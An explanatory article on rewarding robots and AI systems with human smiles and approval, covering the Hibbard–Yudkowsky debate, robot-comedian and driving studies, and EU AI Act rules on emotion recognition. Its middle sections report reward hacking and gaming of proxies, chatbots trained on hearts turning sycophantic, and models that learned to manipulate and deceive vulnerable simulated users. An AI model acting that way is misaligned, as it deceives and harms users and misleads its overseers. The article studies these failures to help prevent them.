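A robot could read every flatmate's face correctly, give each person equal weight and still learn the wrong thing, because its behaviour can change the faces it reads. If smiles are its reward, it will learn to do whatever produces them. Researchers first debated this problem in machines far more powerful than a household robot.

### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

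In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested how to make machines safe even if they became much more intelligent than people. He thought that fixed rules would always be ambiguous, and worried that a machine might search them for loopholes like a lawyer. He proposed instead to train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use that ability to reward more powerful machines when people were happy and penalise them when people were unhappy.

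Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised people's average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. He therefore wanted the machine to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised a different objection in a 2003 email exchange. He argued that a machine could satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness with a euphoric drug, or by replacing people with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom and friends, and that drug addiction makes them unhappy. He compared the machine to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

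The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because most people do not spend their lives seeking the most intense pleasure available. But Hibbard's reward did not require the machine to develop attachments to other things, as people do.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that any machine able to do this would recognise human expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake such pictures for them.

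Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that a machine can easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person and still count both as smiles. Suppose its training examples include three human smiles marked positive, and several frowns, cats and boats marked negative. The rules "human smiles only" and "human smiles and tiny smiley faces" both fit these examples, so the examples don't show which rule the designer wants.

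Hibbard had already answered a version of this argument in a longer exchange in June 2006. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them should learn the same category. He had earlier wanted engineers to fix the machine's idea of happiness in advance, but by then he wanted the machine to keep updating it according to whether people agreed.

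This would probably correct many mistakes in a program that only sorted pictures. It is less reassuring for a machine that acts on the results, because it will tend to find whatever its classifier scores highest, including things nobody has thought to label. The reaction mapping trained without examples of comic failures had a similar weakness.

### What a perfect classifier would not fix

The tiny smiling faces would result from a classifier's mistakes. Yudkowsky also considered a machine that counted exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

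The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An article from IEET, a technology think tank, explains that programmers who ask an AI to make people smile may expect it to tell jokes, but it could instead paralyse people's facial muscles in a beaming smile. Bostrom calls this a "perverse instantiation", meaning that the AI meets the stated goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. The AI might understand those intentions, but its goal would still be to produce smiles, as *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, points out.

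Recognising happiness instead of smiles would rule out the paralysed faces but leave another problem. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard accepted that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify them to be easier to satisfy. He called this the true error in his proposal and considered the argument about smiley faces moot.

The same difficulty applies to a robot that recognises approval without error:

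| What the machine recognises perfectly | How it could still earn reward in an unwanted way |
|---|---|
| Smiles on human faces | Paralyse people's faces in a smile |
| How happy people feel now | Give them a euphoric drug |
| Long-term satisfaction with life | Change people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| A teacher's approval of its work | Hide the jars it has broken |

A household robot can do only the last of these, which doesn't require much intelligence. If the robot happens to knock a broken jar behind the bin and the teacher then looks pleased with the tidy table, the robot will learn to do it again. The teacher's approval is real but based on a mistaken belief about what the robot did.

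Yudkowsky's point about weak machines also applies to ordinary robots. Suppose the sorting robot can only pick things up and put them down, and its teacher smiles mostly when it sorts well. Seeking smiles then leads the robot to sort well, and it passes its tests. If a software update lets it play music, it may discover that music is an easier way to get smiles, which the earlier tests will not have covered.

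A designer cannot check everything a robot might do in advance. With only three basic actions, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten.

In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner objects that Bostrom's definition is too broad, because people often use AI to find solutions they have not thought of. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Its designers had not intended that move, but they had no reason to object to it, because they wanted AlphaGo to win. The important question is therefore whether the AI is maximising what people want.

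### Robots that tell jokes

Smiles and laughter are very close to what people want from a robot comedian. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) built one using Reeti, a robot with a movable face. It could make a sound, pull a face, tell one of three types of joke or combine these. Software estimated how likely the listener was to be smiling and how likely to be laughing, and the robot's reward was the average of the two estimates from the punchline onwards. After trying every option once, the robot usually chose the option with the highest estimated reward, but picked at random 10% of the time.

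Twenty-four students each watched two sessions of 25 actions. In one session the robot learned from their reactions, and in the other it chose actions at random. Half the students saw the learning robot first. Overall, the learning robot did not amuse the students detectably more than the random one.

Weber and colleagues then compared only the first sessions, because they suspected that first impressions had carried over into the second. In the first sessions, the learning robot did better. The published effect size implies about a 73% chance that a randomly chosen student who saw it would show more amusement than one who saw the random robot.

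However, the students who saw the learning robot first also showed more amusement on average across both sessions. A good first impression could explain this, but so could more expressive people being in that group of 12. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but that does not show that they smiled equally often. Comparing each student's two sessions avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no advantage for learning.

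The researchers also measured amusement with the same signal the robot was trying to maximise. In questionnaires, which give a more independent measure, the students sometimes rated the random robot as funnier. Weber and colleagues suggest this was because it varied its act more. The learning robot's reward can therefore miss part of what an audience enjoys.

*Shaping a Social Robot's Humor with Natural Language Generation* (Ritschel and André, 2018) proposes a robot that would turn ordinary remarks into ironic ones and learn from smiles and laughter when to be ironic, but it includes no tests with users. *Multimodal Joke Generation and Paralinguistic Personalization for a Socially-Aware Robot* (Ritschel, Kiderle and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that generates its own jokes and adjusts its delivery to amuse the listener as much as possible.

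In teaching, a smile is only a proxy that the designer measures in place of the good work they want. If a teacher laughs because a sorting robot has dropped a jar, the robot has failed. A robot comedian that gets a laugh by dropping its microphone has still entertained its listener. The two laughs might look identical, and software might detect both correctly.

### Driving towards views that make people smile

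A proxy can still be useful. *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) used smiles to help a simulated car explore a maze. Five people drove through the maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam recorded their faces. The researchers then trained a neural network on about 64,000 video frames to predict, from the view ahead, how likely the driver was to be smiling.

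The car already had a program that imitated a human driver and gave a probability to each of five steering angles. To choose an angle, the researchers added the predicted smile, multiplied by 6:

score = probability of the angle + 6 × predicted smile

Suppose the imitation program gives going straight a probability of .5 and turning left .3, and the predicted smiles are .10 and .15. Going straight scores 1.1 and turning left scores 1.2, so the car turns left.

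Zadok and colleagues ran each version for 2,000 seconds and restarted it after every collision:

| Version | Average time before a collision | Average area covered before a collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 27 |
| Imitation and predicted bodily stress responses | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 23 |

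The car rewarded for smiles covered 46% more ground per run than the car that only imitated a driver, because it went longer without a collision. It covered slightly less ground per second (13.3 m² compared with 13.8 m²).

The drivers' pleasure may have had little to do with this. They may have smiled more when the road ahead was open, in which case the network could have helped just by steering the car towards open space. The researchers could have tested this by training another network on the same smiles matched to the wrong views. They also chose the multiplier by trying several values and keeping the one that worked best, which may make the results look better than they would in a new maze.

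Even so, the experiment avoided the main danger of rewarding smiles. The car could not learn to amuse anyone because nobody was watching it, and the researchers judged it by its driving, not by the smiles it predicted.

### Why choosing the most smiles favours the wrong behaviour

A robot that learns from a live teacher can discover new ways to produce smiles. Suppose its teacher's smiles come either from approval or from something else, such as amusement or finding the robot charming. These figures are invented:

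| Behaviour | Smiles from approval per 100 attempts | Other smiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins the can | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Bins the can slowly, then bows | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Misses the bin, then shrugs | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Throws the can at the plant | 0 | 60 | 60 |

At first, binning the can is the only behaviour the robot has learned. If it discovers the others in order, it will switch to each in turn, because each gets more smiles than the last. Total smiles double from 30 to 60, while those caused by approval fall from 25 to 0.

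This happens because the other smiles vary more between behaviours than approving ones do. A behaviour can rank first by being very good or very entertaining, and here being entertaining can add more smiles.

The same thing happens, less dramatically, when quality and entertainment are unrelated. Suppose a robot has 100 possible behaviours, and the numbers of approving smiles and other smiles each follow a bell curve across them, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 smiles per 100 attempts, respectively. The behaviour with the most smiles will get about 28 more than average, but only about 5.6 of those will come from approval. If the robot could choose by approval alone, it would gain about 12.5 approving smiles.

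In that case, choosing by smiles still improves the robot's work, but by less than half as much as it could. The improvement shrinks if more entertaining behaviours tend to be worse. It disappears when the correlation between the two kinds of smile is −.5, and if the correlation is more strongly negative, the robot's choice tends to be worse than a random one. A negative correlation is plausible because people often laugh when robots make mistakes.

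These calculations assume that the robot knows exactly how often each behaviour produces a smile, so a better camera or a longer recording would not help.

### Chatbots that learned to please

Recent evidence of this problem comes from chatbots, whose users react by tapping a symbol instead of with their faces. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more of the heart symbols that users can attach to its messages. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers first trained a separate model to predict which messages would get one. They then rewarded the chatbot for these predicted hearts, as well as for helpfulness and safety.

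The average predicted score correlated strongly (.95) with changes in how often users gave hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. In a live test, giving the predictions a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

However, both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version trained without hearts, and the one with the larger weight lost more helpfulness. Their tone also became more "positive and bubbly". Han and colleagues found that too much training for hearts could make the chatbot keep ending its messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

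Users often gave hearts to end a conversation on a friendly note, so the chatbot could earn a heart by saying goodbye, without being any more useful. It had learned another way to get hearts, much as the sorting robot learned that bowing produces smiles.

Users who gave hearts more often were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Han and colleagues also found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but the correlation was too weak to keep helpfulness from falling when the researchers trained the chatbot to earn hearts.

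Training on reactions can also teach a system to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

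Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not measure how often this would happen with real people. It still shows why testing a system on a few people may not be enough. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test on 50 randomly chosen people will include no vulnerable users about 36% of the time.

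## Conditions for treating a facial cue as evidence

A designer can weaken a robot's incentive to seek smiles for their own sake by treating a smile as evidence of the teacher's evaluation and rewarding the robot according to the evaluation it infers. If the robot's model already accounts for people smiling when a robot bows, a smile after a bow will add very little to the reward.

### An observation model

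The designer needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each facial reaction in each situation:

P(reaction | evaluation, event, context, person)

The robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer the evaluation from the reaction. Cui and colleagues define the problem similarly but left the event out of their working system.

The reaction is whatever the software reports in a fixed period after the event, including a blank face. A smile rate should measure how often the software reports a smile rather than how often the teacher smiles, so that it already accounts for missed smiles and false alarms. If the designer changes the camera or the software, the old rates no longer apply. The designer also has to choose the period before looking at the results, because someone who tries ten periods and keeps the best one can have up to a 40% chance of finding a difference where none exists.

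A teacher may approve, disapprove or make no evaluation. A model that leaves out the third possibility has to treat every smile as a sign of approval or disapproval. In the earlier example, a smile meant approval 57% of the time, but a robot using such a model would have estimated 75%.

The event is what the robot has just done, according to its own sensors. Suppose a teacher smiles at 40% of the ordinary placements they approve of and 20% of those they disapprove of. They would smile at 65% of throws if they wanted the can thrown, and they smile at 60% of throws they disapprove of. A smile has a likelihood ratio of 2 after a placement but only about 1.08 after a throw. If the robot starts with a 10% probability that the teacher wants cans thrown, ten independent smiles at throws raise it to about 20%. If the robot applied the placement ratio of 2 to those smiles, it would reach 99%.

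The context includes the task, the light and anyone else in the room. Dawel and colleagues note that people's expressions also depend on their relationship with whoever is there, so recording only that the teacher has company may not be enough. A teacher might laugh at a dropped jar when a friend is there but keep a straight face in front of the robot's builder.

The last term, the person, covers the teacher's own habits. With three evaluations, four kinds of event and three contexts, the model has 36 smile rates for each teacher, and few teachers will react often enough for the robot to measure them all. The designer can start with average rates from other people and adjust them as the teacher reacts. Suppose other people smile at 40% of good actions, and the designer gives that average the same weight as 20 observations of the teacher, so that it counts as 8 smiles in 20 actions. If the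 teacher smiles at 2 of the first 20 good actions, the estimate becomes (8 + 2)/(20 + 20), or 25%.

When the robot does something that isn't among the events in its model, it should leave its estimates unchanged, because nobody has measured what a smile at that event means. This only works if the sensors can distinguish the new event from those in the model. If the software records a placement followed by a bow as an ordinary placement, the robot can still earn reward by bowing.

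### A calibration test for one teacher

To measure one teacher's rates, a designer can record their reactions to events that the designer already knows they like or dislike. Cui and colleagues made sure of this with money. In a home, the designer could ask the teacher beforehand what should happen to each object, then run the test in four steps:

1. The teacher ranks the possible outcomes before seeing the robot work.
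2. The robot produces good and bad outcomes in random order, with some pauses in which it does nothing.
3. The software records the teacher's face for the same number of seconds each time.
4. The designer compares how often each cue follows good outcomes, bad outcomes and pauses.

The pauses show how often the teacher smiles when there is nothing to evaluate. The designer should include both dull and funny bad outcomes and count them separately.

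The test needs more events than one might expect. Suppose the true smile rates are .40 after good outcomes and .20 after bad ones. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. The number of events of each kind is then

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × .30 × .70) + 0.84 × √(.40 × .60 + .20 × .80))² / (.40 − .20)²

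Here .30 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and 80% power. The result is just over 81, so the designer needs 82 events of each kind, or 164 in all.

In Cui and colleagues' sorting experiment, each attempt lasted less than 20 seconds and contained at most one event that earned or lost anything. At 20 seconds each, 164 events would take about 55 minutes without pauses. A 15-minute session has room for about 22 events of each kind, which gives only a 30% chance of detecting the difference. The teacher's smiles may therefore be informative even if a short session shows no difference. Any difference it does show is probably exaggerated, because with so few events only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more would be statistically significant.

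The number of events depends heavily on the rates. The second and third rows of this table use the earlier invented figures for good work and dull errors:

| Cue | Rate after good outcomes | Rate after bad outcomes | Events needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | .40 | .20 | 82 |
| Smile | .30 | .20 | 294 |
| Frown | .05 | .25 | 49 |
| Smile, very expressive teacher | .60 | .10 | 14 |

Even the full test gives only rough rates. If the teacher smiled after 40% of 82 good outcomes and 20% of 82 bad ones, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2 to 3.3. Five independent smiles would then multiply the odds of approval by somewhere between about 2.5 and 400. A cautious designer would use a likelihood ratio near the bottom of the interval.

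The calculation also assumes that reactions are independent. If the robot produced good and bad outcomes in separate blocks of five, and reactions within a block correlated at .2, the designer would need 80% more events. Mixing good and bad outcomes within blocks reduces this problem, because a good mood then raises the smile rate after both kinds of outcome.

Few people would still react to the 164th can, so spreading the test over several days makes sense. A household robot could also continue the test during ordinary use by occasionally asking whether an action was good and using the answer to label the person's reaction. Until it has enough labeled reactions, the robot should rely on the answers and give smiles little weight.

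### Checks on software that reads approval

Calibration with one teacher doesn't show that software will work for anyone else. A developer who claims that it reads approval from faces should be able to show the results of these checks:

- New people: the software works on people whose recordings the developer did not use in training.
- New tasks: it works on a task that was not in the training recordings.
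- Comic and costly failures: the test includes mistakes that people find funny and mistakes that cost them something, with separate results for each.
- Results for each teacher: an average accuracy of 75% could mean that the software is right 80% of the time for nine teachers and 30% of the time for the tenth.
- Comparison with task events: the software predicts evaluations better than a model that sees only what the robot did.

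The comparison with task events is easy to overlook. In the tennis study, guessing from who had won the point matched the players' feelings in 88% of rallies. Face-reading software that was right 85% of the time would sound impressive but be less accurate than that guess. It could still be useful if it was right where the guess was wrong, so the developer should compare a model that uses only events with one that uses both events and faces.

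The best events for this comparison are ones that some teachers like and others dislike, such as the robot's singing. A model given only the events can't distinguish pleased teachers from displeased ones, so these are the cases where a robot most needs facial cues.

None of the experiments that turned facial expressions into reward passes every check. Cui and colleagues tested their mapping on new people and on a new task, but not on both at once, because the people who watched the robot arm had also supplied training data. Developers should repeat the checks whenever the robot learns new behaviour.

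### What counts as emotion recognition in EU law

Software that passed all these checks could still be illegal in some places. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as AI intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include facial measurements. The Act counts satisfaction and amusement as emotions, but not pain or fatigue, because they are physical states.

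The Act's definition excludes software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses the expression to infer an emotion. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the European Commission does not count identifying a smile as emotion recognition, but does count concluding that the person is happy.

A robot that learns from smiles is harder to classify. It does not need to label an emotion, whether it uses fixed rewards for smiles or a reaction mapping. A designer might therefore argue that it only detects expressions, or that it infers a judgement rather than an emotion.

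That argument looks weak. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission treats attitudes as emotions when interpreting the Act's ban on emotion recognition, so that nobody can avoid the ban by changing the terminology. Approval is at least close to an attitude, and there is little reason to reward a robot for smiles unless they indicate something like approval. The law firm Freshfields says the Commission also applies the ban to intentions, so it probably wouldn't help to say that the robot infers what people want it to do. A court might still disagree, especially about a robot that only counts smiles.

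### The ban in workplaces and education

The ban covers AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

The European Parliament and Council gave scientific and social reasons for the ban. They wrote that expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. They criticised emotion recognition for its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely correspond to three of Barrett and colleagues' four criteria. They were also concerned about the imbalance of power at work and in education. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, so a designer can't avoid the ban by showing that the software is accurate.

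The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give its non-binding interpretation of the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's description, "workplace" covers any physical or virtual space where people work and includes hiring, while education covers every type and level, with no age limit. The safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and the medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

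### A factory robot and a classroom robot

Suppose a recycling plant buys the sorting robot and trains it on workers' smiles. The ban probably applies, because the robot infers from their faces how they feel about its work. The workers could press a button instead, which gives the robot their judgement without biometric data.

The plant might also want the robot to stop when a worker looks frightened. This could qualify for the safety exception if there is an explicit need for it and stopping protects the worker from the arm. Stopping to save a jar would not qualify. The plant could not reuse the recordings to teach the robot to sort, because the Commission does not allow data collected under the exception to be used for anything else. Software that detects only fatigue would fall outside the definition.

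The EU recently changed the rules for safety components such as emergency stops. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that manufacturers can rely on technical standards in the meantime, and that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. The change mainly concerns AI that keeps machinery safe, so it probably does not make it legal to use workers' smiles to teach a robot to sort.

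The same ban applies to robot tutors in schools. Gordon and colleagues' preschool tutor was rewarded partly for how positive the children's feelings seemed, so a company probably could not sell it to preschools in the EU today. Researchers might still be able to repeat the experiment, because the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Telling parents about the camera would not make the commercial tutor legal because, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Act's duty to inform people does not override its bans. The tutor could instead learn from whether the children's answers were right, or from buttons they press. A therapy robot might qualify for the medical exception, but the Commission limits this to devices with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements.

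### Homes and other settings in late 2026

In October 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* page still listed emotion recognition in workplaces and education as a banned practice. The Omnibus, which became law in July, had added AI that produces non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material to the list.

Elsewhere, including in homes, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Its requirements for high-risk systems are meant to address problems such as bias and poor accuracy. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition. A robot model already on sale by then need not meet them until its design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give examples of what counts as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's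 *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* notes that the Commission wants companies to interpret the exemptions narrowly.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The duty does not cover people who use such a system privately, so this rule would not require the owner of a household robot to warn guests.

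The Omnibus also affects how developers can check whether their software works equally well for different groups. Testing it on people with facial palsy, for example, involves health data, which EU law protects strictly. Developers may now process such data to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data would not be enough, so they would first have to consider alternatives such as the artificial faces that Büchner and colleagues generated.
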